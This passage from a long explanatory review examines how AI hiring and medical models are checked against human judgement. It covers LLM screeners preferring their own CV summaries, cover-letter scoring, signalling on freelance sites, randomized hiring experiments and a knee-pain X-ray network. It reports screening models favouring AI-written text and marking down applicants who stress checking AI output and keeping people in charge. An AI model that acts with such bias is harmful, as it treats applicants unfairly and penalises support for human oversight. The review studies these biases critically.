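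Each model compared the human summaries only with its own, so these figures don't show that the models prefer their own writing to that of other models. Xu and colleagues also had three of the models compare their summaries with one another's. After the same adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own by 12 to 16 points, but GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's over its own by 18 points, and Llama 3.3 70B showed little preference. A shared preference for AI prose, like the one Żatuchin found in the product experiment, would explain most of these results.

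### Whether the AI summaries were simply clearer

To hold quality constant, the researchers used a regression that controlled for each summary's length, long words, tone, pronouns and grammar, and for how closely it matched the rest of the CV. The regression estimates how a model would choose between two summaries that scored the same on all of these. But a muddled sentence and a clear one can have the same length, tone and number of pronouns, so the AI summaries may still have been clearer.

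The summaries also differed in content. One applicant wrote that they wanted a job in customer service and were good at solving network problems. GPT-4o's summary of the same CV included a degree from Ohio State University, fluency in English and Twi, and work as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook. A model that saw only the two summaries had good reason to prefer the second. A screener with the whole CV would have found those facts either way, so the experiment probably overstates the preference a real screener would show.

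Xu and colleagues partly addressed this in a second test, in which the models reworded the human summaries without adding or removing anything. By my reading of the paper's formula, the preference would be 49% for GPT-4o instead of 82%, and between 47% and 69% across the larger models.

A large preference therefore remains when the content is the same. But the prompt asked for a clearer, more polished version, so clearer writing could still explain it.

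The researchers also asked 18 people to compare summaries. Each person judged 30 pairs, and three people judged each pair. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries, even where people thought the human-written one was better. That would be harmful self-preference if people's choices are the right criterion, but the people and the models were asked different questions. The people could open the full CV and picked the summary that represented it better, while the models picked the stronger candidate without seeing the CV. If an AI summary made a modest career sound impressive, people could reasonably reject it and models could reasonably prefer it.

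The experiment shows that the models can give the same person different ratings as a candidate, which is a fault in a screener however good the writing is. It doesn't establish that the models misjudged the writing.

### Shortlists and remedies

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in all 24 occupations. In each run, a model received two summaries for each of five candidates, one written by a human and one by the model itself, and chose four of the ten. A model with no preference would choose two of each kind on average. Candidates with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting and smallest in fields such as agriculture.

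It is unclear how many of the four places the 60% figure represents. If it is a ratio, the AI summaries would get about 2.5. But Xu and colleagues also use "more likely" for differences in percentage points, and if they do so here, the AI summaries would get more than three. The advantage also depends on who else applies, and would disappear if every applicant used the same model.

The researchers tried two remedies. In the first, they told the model to consider only the content and ignore whether a person or an AI had written it. In the second, they took a majority vote among the original model and the two smallest Llama models, which had little or no preference for their own summaries.

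| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original preference | 82% | 79% | 72% |
| With the instruction | 61% | 30% | 60% |
| With the majority vote | 30% | 23% | 29% |

Only the vote more than halved the preference in all three models, but, worryingly, it may have done so by adding randomness. If the two small models chose at random, they would agree half the time and outvote the large model, making the result random. The rest of the time, the large model would decide. This would halve the large model's preference for its own summaries, but also any preference it had for better candidates. Consistent with this, the small models' choices had little to do with the features that Xu and colleagues measured. Before adopting the vote, an employer would need to check that it still picks strong candidates over weak ones, which this experiment can't show because each pair of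 summaries described the same person.

### Scoring with and without the letter

In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when all applicants use AI but not all use the same model. They chose ten job adverts, from primary school teacher to chief financial officer, and 50 CVs for each. A program that compares the meaning of texts split each group of 50 candidates into 25 strong ones, whose CVs were closest to the advert, and 25 weaker ones with some relevant background. Each of eleven models then wrote a letter for each of the 500 candidates, 5,500 in total.

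Nine of those models also scored every candidate from 1 to 10 on the CV alone, on the letter alone, and on both together. They repeated each evaluation four times, for a total of 414,000 evaluations.

| | CV only | Letter only | CV and letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 18,000 | 198,000 | 198,000 |
| Average score, strong candidates | 4.20 | 6.05 | 4.83 |
| Average score, weaker candidates | 1.95 | 4.16 | 2.71 |
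| Evaluators' agreement on which model wrote best | – | 0.63 | 0.27 |

Weaker candidates judged on a letter alone looked about as good as strong candidates judged on their CVs. The evaluators largely agreed about which models wrote the best letters. When they saw only the letters, those by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate, and those by Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.53 points below it. When they also saw the CV, the best models' advantage shrank to 0.12 points and the ranking changed, with GPT-4o-mini falling from second place to slightly below average.

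Some evaluators favoured their own letters, but other evaluators also rated those letters above average, which accounts for part of the difference. When the evaluators could see the CV, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points above average on a 10-point scale, GPT-5-mini 0.19 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.14. Subtracting the average margin that the other evaluators gave the same letters reduces these figures to roughly 0.14, 0.08 and 0.02.

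The two models at the bottom, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, were the only ones small enough to run on an applicant's own laptop. Pagan and colleagues see them as representing applicants who can't pay for better models, a group that employment law does not protect as such. The experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of running locally, because both local models were small. Some of the penalty is also obviously due to length, since DeepSeek-R1-8B's letters averaged 288 words when the prompt asked for 350 to 400. It is reasonable to rate those letters lower, but their length doesn't make the applicants less qualified.

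The researchers ranked each job's 50 candidates by their CV-only scores and treated the top 25 as the correct shortlist. They then added letters, using one model for the whole top half and another for the whole bottom half, and counted how many of the top 25 dropped out. When the same model wrote every letter, about 8% dropped out, or two in 25. In the worst pairing, with Llama 3.1 8B writing for the top half and DeepSeek V3.2 for the bottom half, a further 7.3% dropped out, or 1.8 in 25. For some individual evaluators, this additional loss reached 3.2 in 25. Real applicants would not divide so neatly by model, so a typical shortlist should change less, although applicants who use no AI might do worse than any group in this study.

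### What the CV-only score assumes

The CV-only score works as a merit baseline here because the models wrote the letters from the CV and the advert alone, so a letter could not add any true fact about the candidate that the CV lacked. If two letters for the same candidate get different scores, the difference must come from the writing or from random variation between runs. This holds even if the evaluators are poor judges of CVs, because the candidate is the same in both cases.

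The count of displaced candidates depends on the stronger assumption that the evaluators' CV-only ranking is right. In support, Pagan and colleagues show that the evaluators' rankings correlated at 0.92 and that their top halves matched the program's split for about 90% of candidates. But models often make the same errors, and both methods may reward a CV that happens to use the advert's vocabulary. No recruiter checked the rankings, and none of the candidates had applied for these jobs. Even the "strong" candidates averaged 4.20, which is in the part of the scale meant for people without enough specific experience.

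Models can also misjudge CVs when there is no cover letter. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), four models compared pairs of CVs, and all four picked the stronger one more often when it came second. Two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first. Pagan and colleagues avoided this order effect by having the evaluators score candidates one at a time. A better test of the baseline would compare the scores with interviews or later performance at work.

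Outside the experiment, letters do add facts that aren't on the CV, such as the reason for a career break or an extra project, so a screener who changes the ranking after reading them may be correcting it. The CV may not be neutral either. Applicants now use models to write CVs too, and the results of Xu and colleagues suggest that this would affect the CV-only score.

### A good letter and a good candidate

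Pagan and colleagues traced the evaluators' preferences to measurable features of the letters. Similarity in meaning to the job advert raised scores most, and readability had about a third as much effect. Once they had accounted for the job, the candidate and the evaluator's strictness, these features explained the remaining differences in scores about as well as which model wrote the letter. The evaluators therefore seem to respond to how a letter reads and what it covers, and there is little sign that they recognise its author.

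A readable letter that addresses the advert need not come from a better candidate, though most employers would agree that it is a better letter. The 11 letters for one accountant differed in readability and in fit with the advert, but the accountant's ability was the same. Fit with the advert can even mislead, because all 11 models leaned more towards the advert's language, relative to the CV's, when the candidate was weaker. Pagan and colleagues suggest that the models were making up for a thin CV.

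The regression may overstate how much the evaluators reward style. Almost every model wrote more readable letters for strong candidates, and a letter about relevant experience will naturally resemble the advert. Some of the apparent effect of these features may therefore come from evaluators favouring stronger candidates.

When a job consists of writing, an employer can treat the application letter as a sample of the applicant's work. A charity hiring someone to write appeals to donors can therefore judge the letter on its readability, but only if the applicant wrote it. If GPT-5 wrote it, the charity has a sample of GPT-5's work, which it could get without hiring anybody. If the charity's staff use GPT-5 every day, it may want people who get good results from it, and the letter is some evidence of that skill. Giving all the applicants the same model and the same task would be a fairer test,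 because it would remove the advantage of having paid for a better model.

### When letters stopped predicting good work

Before chatbots, employers could learn something about a candidate from a cover letter even when the job involved no writing. Economists call this signalling, after a model that Michael Spence published in 1973. If good workers find it easier or more worthwhile to make an effort, making that effort distinguishes them, even if the employer has no use for the result. Such a signal helps an employer in a hurry. In Dartmouth Tuck's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, the economist Anaïs Galdin describes employers on Freelancer.com receiving around 60 applications within a few minutes.

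In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) examined 2.7 million applications for small coding jobs on that site between 2021 and 2024. They used a language model to score how closely each application addressed the job post. Before ChatGPT's release, a one-standard-deviation increase in that score improved an applicant's chances of being hired as much as asking for $26 less. Among applicants hired in that period, those who scored one standard deviation higher were about five percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Applicants who spent longer on their applications tailored them more closely and also did better work.

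In the later data, from spring and summer 2024, tailoring no longer predicted a five-star job, and its value to employers had fallen to $15. Time spent on the application still predicted good work, but employers can't see how long an applicant spent. Among applications from the site's own AI writing tool, the more tailored ones had taken less time.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which cover letters carry no information. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The 19% is a simulated result, though Pagan and colleagues cite it as something that happened. It also depends on estimates of ability, which Galdin and Silbert inferred from how workers bid and how much effort they made. In the real data, employers still gave tailored letters some weight and could look for other evidence.

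Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found employers doing so on the same site. After the AI writing tool appeared in April 2023, the correlation between getting a reply from the employer and tailoring fell by 52%, while the correlation between getting a reply and an applicant's reputation score rose by 22%. They detected no change in the number of jobs filled or completed, though they followed the market for only five months. Relying on reputation may protect employers but disadvantage newcomers, who have not yet built one. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, studied Upwork, a similar site, and found that the information in workers' profiles became less important and price more important in the kinds of work most exposed to AI.

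Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, show that AI can make applications more or less informative, depending on whether it improves experts' applications more than other people's. Suppose an expert's letter would score 8 out of 10 without AI and a novice's would score 5. If a chatbot raises them to 9 and 8, the gap shrinks from three points to one, and the employer will make more mistakes. Now suppose the expert writes poor English, so the letters start at 5 and 4. If a chatbot fixes the English and raises them to 8 and 5, the gap grows from one point to three, and the employer can identify the expert more easily.

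In experiments by Cowgill and colleagues, people wrote pitches to employers or investors with and without ChatGPT. Overall, access to ChatGPT made evaluators' errors about applicants' expertise 4% to 9% larger, but it made evaluators more accurate about applicants from non-English-speaking countries. A preference for clear writing can therefore help an employer find good candidates in one group of applicants and make it harder to find them in another.

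These results also make past hiring decisions harder to use as a human baseline. Employers who favoured tailored letters in 2021 were using a proxy that worked, but that proxy has since largely failed. A model that learned to copy their decisions would still rely on it, and would still agree closely with the old human judgements.

### Applicants who are cautious about AI

Screening models also respond to what applicants say about AI. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (Mao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 566 CVs from the public collection that Xu and Pagan used. A model rewrote each CV's opening paragraph in four ways, keeping the facts and roughly the same length. One version expressed trust in AI, one described using it pragmatically, one didn't mention it, and one stressed checking AI output and keeping people in charge of decisions. Seven models then compared versions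 of the same CV, with each pair shown in both orders.

The models mainly penalised caution. All seven preferred each of the other versions to the cautious one, which lost to the pragmatic version by 16 to 81 percentage points, depending on the model, and to the version that didn't mention AI by 6 to 62 points. The models didn't consistently reward open trust in AI. Some preferred the trusting version to the pragmatic one, but Gemini 3 Flash preferred the pragmatic one by 34 points.

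Enthusiasm for AI could be relevant to an employer that is introducing it. But checking a machine's output is part of doing many jobs well, including accounting, so a screener that marks applicants down for it is penalising a qualification. Mao and colleagues illustrate the danger with simulated company boards made up entirely of GPT-4o members. Boards told to trust AI approved 86.5% of proposals with a fatal flaw, while cautious boards approved 14.9%, and both approved 97.5% of the sound ones. This shows that GPT-4o follows instructions about caution, but it is weak evidence about how human directors would behave.

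The penalty was limited when candidates' real qualifications differed, so it probably matters most when candidates are similarly qualified. Telling the models to separate attitudes to AI from merit reduced the penalty more than standard prompts against bias did. Mao and colleagues did not run the same comparison with human recruiters, who may also prefer an applicant who sounds keen on new technology. If they do, comparing the models' choices with theirs would not reveal the penalty.

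## Hiring tools checked against interviews and later work

An employer can test a hiring model by interviewing or hiring people whom only the model would pick and seeing how they do, rather than only comparing its choices with recruiters' choices. Few employers have tried this. The results so far mostly favour the models, but they are based on far fewer people than the size of the studies suggests.

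### The applicants nobody interviewed

It would be easier to look through old applications and check whether the model would have picked the people who did well. The trouble is that employers know how people performed only if they took them on, which researchers call the selective-labels problem. Suppose a recruiter and a model each pick 20 of the same 100 applicants, and the employer interviews only the recruiter's 20:

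| | Applicants | Passed the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Picked by both | 8 | 4 |
| Picked by the recruiter only | 12 | 3 |
| Picked by the model only | 12 | unknown |
| Picked by neither | 68 | unknown |

The recruiter's success rate is 7 in 20, or 35%. The model's could be anything from 4 in 20 to 16 in 20, depending on how the 12 people nobody interviewed would have done. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) report in *Hiring as Exploration* that developers commonly count every rejected applicant as a failure in the data they use to train hiring models. Testing this model the same way would put its success rate at 20%, below the recruiter's, without any evidence about those 12 people.

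### Letting chance overrule the recruiter

The most reliable remedy is to choose at random who gets an interview, even if recruiters object. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes such an experiment at a large company hiring software engineers. The company trained a model on several hundred thousand old CVs to predict who would get an offer, then used it to score about 40,000 new applicants. About 800 had at least a 10% predicted chance of an offer. A random half of these got an interview automatically, and recruiters handled the other half as usual. Neither these recruiters nor the interviewers knew which candidates the model had approved.

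Recruiters chose to interview about 50% of the usual half. In the automatic half the figure was about 80%, and most of the rest had withdrawn. The additional 30% are people whom recruiters would have rejected. Since chance made the two halves alike, any additional offers in the automatic half must have gone to them:

pass rate of model-only candidates = (difference in offer rates) / (difference in interview rates)

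Of the additional interviews, 37% led to offers, or about 11 in every 30. According to the abstract, these candidates were also 14% more likely to pass than those whom both the model and the recruiters liked, but the draft's results section leaves the figures for this comparison blank.

The additional 30% is only about 120 people, and by a rough calculation, the standard error of the 37% is about 10 percentage points. So the experiment is good evidence that recruiters turned away many people who could pass, but weaker evidence that these people were better than the ones recruiters chose. It also predates chatbots, which may have changed what employers can learn from the wording of a CV.

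Random advancement works as a test only if the automatic invitation affects the result solely by getting someone an interview, so the interviewers had to be unaware of who had received one. It also requires that interviewing one candidate doesn't take a job from another. That was a reasonable assumption here, because the company made an offer to everyone who passed. At a firm with five vacancies, the additional candidates would have taken places from the others.

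An employer could do without the randomization by interviewing everyone the model picks as well as everyone the recruiters pick. This works only if the recruiters choose independently of the model. When Cowgill's recruiters judged the model's candidates without knowing about the model, they approved 60% of those who hadn't withdrawn, compared with 85% when they knew the model had chosen the candidates. An employer who showed recruiters the model's choices before asking for their opinion would find much less disagreement to study.

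### How a model can improve on its teachers

This model found good candidates whom recruiters had missed, even though everyone the recruiters rejected was counted as a failure in its training data. Cowgill argues that the recruiters' inconsistency made this possible.

Suppose recruiters repeatedly choose between a candidate from an obscure college, who has a 60% chance of passing, and one from a famous college, who has a 30% chance. They prefer the famous college, but their mood varies and they pick the obscure one 40% of the time. For every 100 choices, the records will show 24 passes from obscure colleges and 18 from famous ones. A model trained on these records will always pick the candidate from the obscure college, who is indeed more likely to pass.

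If recruiters pick the obscure college only 20% of the time, the records will show 12 successes from the obscure college and 24 from the famous one. The model will then always pick the famous college and do worse than the recruiters, who sometimes chose correctly by chance. The same training method can therefore correct a bias or make it permanent. Cowgill also shows that a model fits the old decisions best when they were consistent, which is when it is least likely to correct them. Close agreement with past hiring decisions is thus a poor reason to trust a hiring model.

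### Thousands of applicants and seventy interviews

In *Better Together* (2025), Aka, Palikot and colleagues randomly assigned about 37,000 applicants for a junior developer job to one of two routes. On one route, an AI system interviewed applicants and recruiters used its reports to choose finalists. On the other, recruiters chose finalists with the help of an automated CV score. Each route produced 35 finalists. Human interviewers, who didn't know which route a candidate had taken, passed 54% of the finalists from the AI-interview route and 34% from the other.

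That is 19 people against 12. The 20-point difference has a standard error of 12 points, so it is not significant at the usual 5% level, although the paper's table marks it as significant. Adjusting for the finalists' characteristics raises the estimate to 26 points, which is significant at that level. But the two routes select differently for some of those characteristics, such as age and experience, so the adjustment removes part of what the experiment set out to measure.

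Both routes used an algorithm, and recruiters had the final say on both, so the experiment compares two kinds of information given to recruiters. Two of the researchers work for micro1, which sells the interviewing system and advertised the job.

Five months later, 23% of those who had passed the AI interview listed a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 18% of those with the top CV score. This difference may reflect applicants' willingness to spend 40 minutes on an application rather than the AI's ability to choose well. Only 24% of the applicants invited to the AI interview completed it, and those who completed it and failed found jobs at about the same rate as those who passed.

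### Getting more from past decisions

Li and colleagues used existing records of 88,666 applications for consulting, finance and data jobs at a Fortune 500 company, where recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants on the CV alone. They measured quality by whether the company hired an applicant after interviews and a vote by the hiring team. No model took part in the process, so a model's choices could not have influenced the interviewers. The researchers dealt with the missing outcomes for applicants who were not interviewed in three ways.

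They first looked only at applicants who had been interviewed. They built a conventional model to predict who would be hired and a second model to imitate the recruiters, then took the half of the applicants that each model ranked highest. The company had hired 17% of the people picked only by the conventional model and 7% of those picked only by the imitation. This comparison could be unfair to the recruiters, because their main contribution may have been to reject hopeless applicants before the interviews.

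The second method uses interviewed applicants to stand in for similar ones the recruiters rejected. If recruiters interviewed one in ten of the physics graduates the model would pick, each of those interviewed counts ten times. By this method, the company would have hired 32% of the model's picks, compared with 10% of the recruiters'. This assumes that recruiters didn't reject people for good reasons missing from the data. That is plausible here, because the recruiters never met the applicants and saw mostly the same standardised information as the researchers. But 32% is well above the roughly 18% hired among the quarter of interviewees whom the model scored highest, so the estimate probably depends heavily on a few people who were each counted many times.

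The third method uses differences in strictness between recruiters. Suppose a strict recruiter interviews 10 of 100 applicants and the company hires 4 of them, while a lenient recruiter interviews 20 of another 100 and the company hires 6. If the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, the two groups are alike, and the 10 extra interviews produced 2 extra hires. Borderline applicants therefore have a success rate of 20%, although the lenient recruiter's average is 30%.

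This works only if the recruiter affects the result solely by granting the interview, and if the lenient recruiter would also have accepted everyone the strict one accepted. If the two prefer different people, the additional 10 are not borderline cases. Li and colleagues found that strict and lenient recruiters ranked applicants similarly. Borderline applicants with high model scores were more likely to be hired than those with low scores, so the company could have done better by following the model when its recruiters were undecided. The applicants chosen by strict recruiters did no better than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that recruiters were not spotting merit that was missing from the data.

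The conventional model would have reduced the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those interviewed from 9.4% to 4.2%. Li and colleagues also tested a model that gives extra credit to applicants who differ from those in its data, so that it can learn how they perform. It would have raised the share to 24.3%, with an estimated hiring rate of 27%. Both models outperformed the recruiters by the company's own criterion, though one would have selected proportionally fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did, and the other more. The direction of a difference in preferences therefore doesn't show which evaluator is more accurate.

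### The outcome test and the marginal candidate

The difference between average and borderline candidates also matters for detecting discrimination. The outcome test, which economists usually credit to Gary Becker, compares how often the people selected from each group succeed. If an employer demands more from women than from men, the women it hires should do better on average. A higher success rate therefore seems to show that a group faced a stricter standard. The test is attractive because it needs no data on rejected applicants.

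Suppose an employer knows each candidate's chance of success and accepts everyone above 0.50. The accepted candidates have chances of 0.55 and 0.90 in the first group, and 0.55 and 0.60 in the second. Both groups faced the same cutoff, but their averages are 0.725 and 0.575 because the first group included an outstanding candidate. The outcome test compares these averages, so it would wrongly suggest that the employer demanded more from the first group.

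The test can also get the direction of the bias wrong. If the employer raises the bar for the second group to 0.58, it rejects the candidate at 0.55 and the group's average rises to 0.60. This is still below 0.725, so the test suggests that the employer favours the second group, even though the employer is discriminating against that group.

Finding the bar requires looking at marginal candidates, the ones who only just got in. With the common cutoff, the weakest successful candidate in each group has a chance of 0.55, which correctly suggests equal treatment. Once the employer raises the bar for the second group, its weakest successful candidate has a chance of 0.60, which correctly suggests a stricter standard.

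Real employers don't know these chances, but they can estimate how well marginal candidates in each group would do by advancing candidates near the cutoff at random or by using differences in strictness. Both methods need a lot of data. Cowgill's experiment had only about 120 model-only candidates, and dividing them by race or sex would leave some groups too small for a reliable estimate.

Averages can mislead in the same way when an employer compares a model with its recruiters. If both pick the same 15 outstanding candidates but differ on the other 5, the average success rates of the candidates they pick will be close even if the model is much better at choosing those 5.

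### Interviews, output and staying in the job

Interview results are human judgements too. Interviewers who don't know which candidates the model chose can't favour them for that reason, but they still have their own tastes. Li and colleagues cite a study of elite firms in which one recruiter loved anyone who played squash. If interviewers share that taste, a model can raise the pass rate by sending them squash players without making the company any better off. Li and colleagues acknowledge that managers' performance ratings have the same weakness, and they present their results as a test of whether the company could choose better by its own standards.

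The recruiters' job was to find people who would pass the interviews, and they were doing it badly. This result doesn't show whether the interviews identify good workers.

Measures of output depend less on opinion. Cowgill counted the lines of code that new employees added and deleted, and both counts were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations higher for the model's candidates. Colleagues reviewed all code, which should have discouraged padding, but the best programmer doesn't always change the most lines. If 37% of 120 people passed and 87% of those accepted the offer, the comparison covers only about 40 employees. Selective labels are a problem here too, because nobody can observe the output of people who failed the interview.

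Retention is easy to record but ambiguous. People may stay because the job suits them or because nobody else wants them. In Cowgill's study, the candidates whom only the model selected were more likely to accept an offer and less likely to show evidence of competing offers. Other employers may have overlooked these candidates despite their ability, or may have had good reason not to want them. The output figures favour the first explanation.

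The largest study with retention data is *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), an experiment with 70,000 applicants. An AI voice agent interviewed some applicants and human recruiters interviewed others, but recruiters evaluated every interview and made every hiring decision. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more still employed after 30 days. The last two figures are nearly equal, so people who started work were about as likely to stay after either kind of interview. This suggests that the additional hires didn't come from a lower standard, at least judging by a month's retention. Empiricrafting's discussion of the study, *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?*, adds that dismissals did not differ significantly. The results support using AI to conduct interviews, but the study didn't test how well AI judges applicants.

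*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of hiring systems, cites a study by Hoffman and colleagues of 15 service companies, in which managers who overruled a hiring test more often made worse hires on average. This is only a correlation, and managers might overrule the test more often when good applicants are scarce.

### Success with other employers

In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised three kinds of technology job in the United States and had both a commercial AI tool and professional recruiters score 1,019 recorded interviews. The recruiters didn't know about the AI scores or the experiment. A year later, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn and found about 80% of them. Because they looked for success with any employer, rather than relying on one employer's decisions, they could include people whom either evaluator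 would have rejected.

The AI tool scored women 0.19 standard deviations higher than the recruiters did, and it scored applicants from under-represented minorities, mostly Black and Hispanic, 0.21 higher. Men made up 63% of the recruiters' top quarter and 48% of the tool's. The table shows how many percentage points the chance of each outcome rose when a score rose by one standard deviation.

| | AI score | Recruiters' score |
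|---|---|---|
| New job or role | 7.2 | 3.9 |
| Unemployed applicant found work | 7.9 | 1.2 |
| Senior job title | 6.1 | −1.2 |

The AI and the recruiters were both weak predictors, and the AI score explained only 2% of the variation in who got a new job or role. With both scores in the same regression, the AI's advantage on that outcome was significant only at the 10% level. Usually only one recruiter scored each interview, and when several did, their scores correlated at 0.66. Averaging many recruiters' scores would have removed the noise in individual scores and raised the recruiters' 3.9 to about 4.8, still below the AI's 7.2.

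Whether an applicant gets a new job is an imperfect measure of quality because it depends on the judgement of other employers, who may discriminate. Some of them may also use the same AI tool, since more than 60% of the hundred largest American companies used the platform that provides it. If the tool gives an applicant high scores wherever she applies, those scores partly cause the success they predict.

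Avery and colleagues found that a higher score went with about the same increase in the chance of a new job for men and women, and for minority and other applicants. This doesn't show whether women and men with the same score were equally likely to find one, which is what sufficiency requires. If women found jobs less often than men with the same AI score, the tool may have scored women too high, or employers may have been too hard on them.

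## Two medical scores: knee pain and the need for care

Employers seldom find out how a rejected applicant would have done, but hospitals often have a second measurement of the same patient. Two well-known American studies used such measurements to judge an algorithm and reached opposite conclusions. In one, on knee X-rays, a neural network seemed to detect something that the radiologists' grade misses. In the other, on health costs, an algorithm predicted costs accurately but understated how ill Black patients were. Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer worked on both studies.

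### Pain that the X-ray grade leaves unexplained

Radiologists commonly grade osteoarthritis of the knee from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black Americans report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from damage in the knee that the scale doesn't measure, or from something outside the knee, such as stress. The cause affects the choice of treatment, because knee replacement treats only damage in the knee.

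Pierson and colleagues looked for the missing damage in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2021. According to *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, the study was new because they built an algorithm specifically to remedy a health disparity. They used X-rays of 4,172 people who had or were at high risk of knee osteoarthritis and had filled in a questionnaire that gives each knee a pain score from 0 to 100. They trained a network to predict the pain scores from the X-rays of 2,877 of these people, then tested it on the other 1,295. A network trained only on the radiologists' grade could at best have copied the radiologists. This network also had to predict that grade and 18 other features of the image during training, which steered it towards medically meaningful patterns, but pain was its main target.

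In the test group, Black patients reported 10.6 points more pain than the others. To find out how much of this gap a measure of severity explains, the researchers fitted

pain = constant + g × (1 if the patient is Black, otherwise 0) + c × severity + error

Without the severity term, g is the whole gap of 10.6 points. With it, g is the gap between Black patients and others whose knees look equally bad on that measure. The share explained is the fall in g divided by 10.6. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade lowers g only to 9.7, but adjusting for the network's score lowers it to 6.1. The same calculation works for patients with lower incomes and for those without a college degree:

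| | Pain gap (points) | Gap left after the grade | Gap left after the network's score | Share explained by the grade | Share explained by the network's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% | 43% |
| Income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% | 32% |
| Education | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% | 30% |

For race, the 95% intervals are 3% to 16% for the grade and 33% to 56% for the network's score, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

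The network's score also explained more of the variation in individual patients' pain than the grade did, 16% compared with 10%. In a regression that included both, the grade made no significant contribution. Among people who started with the same pain, those whose score was one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits. The X-rays therefore seem to contain information about pain that the grade leaves out. *Comparing image analysis approaches versus expert readers* (Minciullo, Parkes and colleagues, 2018) had already suggested that X-rays and pain might appear only weakly related because researchers had not measured the right features.

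Surgeons tend to operate on knees with higher grades, so the choice of measure could affect who gets a new knee. Pierson and colleagues simulated a rule that makes a knee eligible if it is both severely painful and severely damaged. When they replaced the grade with the network's score, while keeping the number of knees classed as severely damaged the same, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%. They call this analysis speculative because they had no data on how surgeons decided.

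### What the network may have detected

Predicting pain from a picture of the knee is not enough to show that the pain is in the knee, although slides on the National Academies website about the study contain that argument. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on knee X-rays from the same collection, the Osteoarthritis Initiative, to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. According to ZME Science, the networks were right 73% of the time about beer and 63% about beans. Those figures are hard to judge without knowing how many patients avoid each, but Dartmouth Health, where Schilling works, calls the accuracy surprising and says the predictions have no medical basis.

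The networks presumably predicted an aversion to beer from patterns in the images that happen to go with diet, rather than from the knee itself. This fault is called shortcut learning. In *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, Murphy quotes the team's warning that "deep learning was designed for prediction, not hypothesis testing". The pain network could also have used shortcuts, such as signs of body weight, the clinic that took the X-ray, or race itself.

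Race is the most troublesome of these because of how the regression works. The number of points a measure explains equals c times the difference between the two groups' average severity. The researchers put both measures on the scale of the pain score, so c is near 1 for each. Black patients' knees therefore look about 1 point worse than other patients' by the grade and about 5 points worse by the network's score. The larger difference could mean that the network detects more damage, or that it identifies Black patients from their X-rays and has learned to give them higher scores because they report more pain.

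Pierson and colleagues found that the score still predicted pain after they adjusted for race, income and education, though the slope fell from 0.94 to 0.83. The network therefore can't be detecting only social group. It could still be detecting both knee damage and race, in which case the 43% figure would be too high.

In a more helpful experiment, they retrained the network without any Black patients, so it couldn't learn that Black patients report more pain. It still explained about a fifth of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on the same number of patients, but with Black patients included, explained 4.9 times as much as the grade. The researchers interpret this to mean that a network needs to be trained on Black patients' knees to learn what causes pain in them, but recognising race would produce the same improvement. A fifth is therefore the safer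 figure, although even the network trained without Black patients could have picked up signs of poverty.

The other checks also support the study, though not conclusively. Networks trained at four of the five recruitment sites and tested at the fifth explained 31% of the racial gap on average, compared with 7% for the grade, so quirks of a particular clinic can't fully explain the result. Adjusting for body mass index, age, injuries, smoking and other personal details lowered the slope only to 0.77. Heatmaps showed the network relying on the joint itself, but this is weak evidence. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* notes that the predictions about refried beans came with heatmaps too, and *Mask of Truth* found that a network analysing photographs of the eye can focus on the right region and still use the wrong feature.

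If the network does detect damage, nobody has fully identified what kind. It could be damage to cartilage or to the meniscus, the pad between the bones. Radiologists normally assess such damage with an MRI scan, but *Standard knee radiographs enable deep learning inference* (2026) reports that networks can infer it from ordinary X-rays. However, about a fifth of the observations in the pain study included MRI scores for cartilage, meniscus and bone marrow, and among these the MRI scores explained only 2% of the racial gap, compared with 52% for the network's score. Either the MRI scores also miss the damage that causes the pain, or the network is responding to something other than damage.

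Pain reports also contain errors. If Black patients gave higher numbers for the same pain, part of the 10.6 points would be a difference in reporting, and a network that recognised race could learn to reproduce it. Having doctors rate the pain instead would not remove the problem, because studies have found racial biases in how observers judge Black people's pain.

### Later evidence on knees

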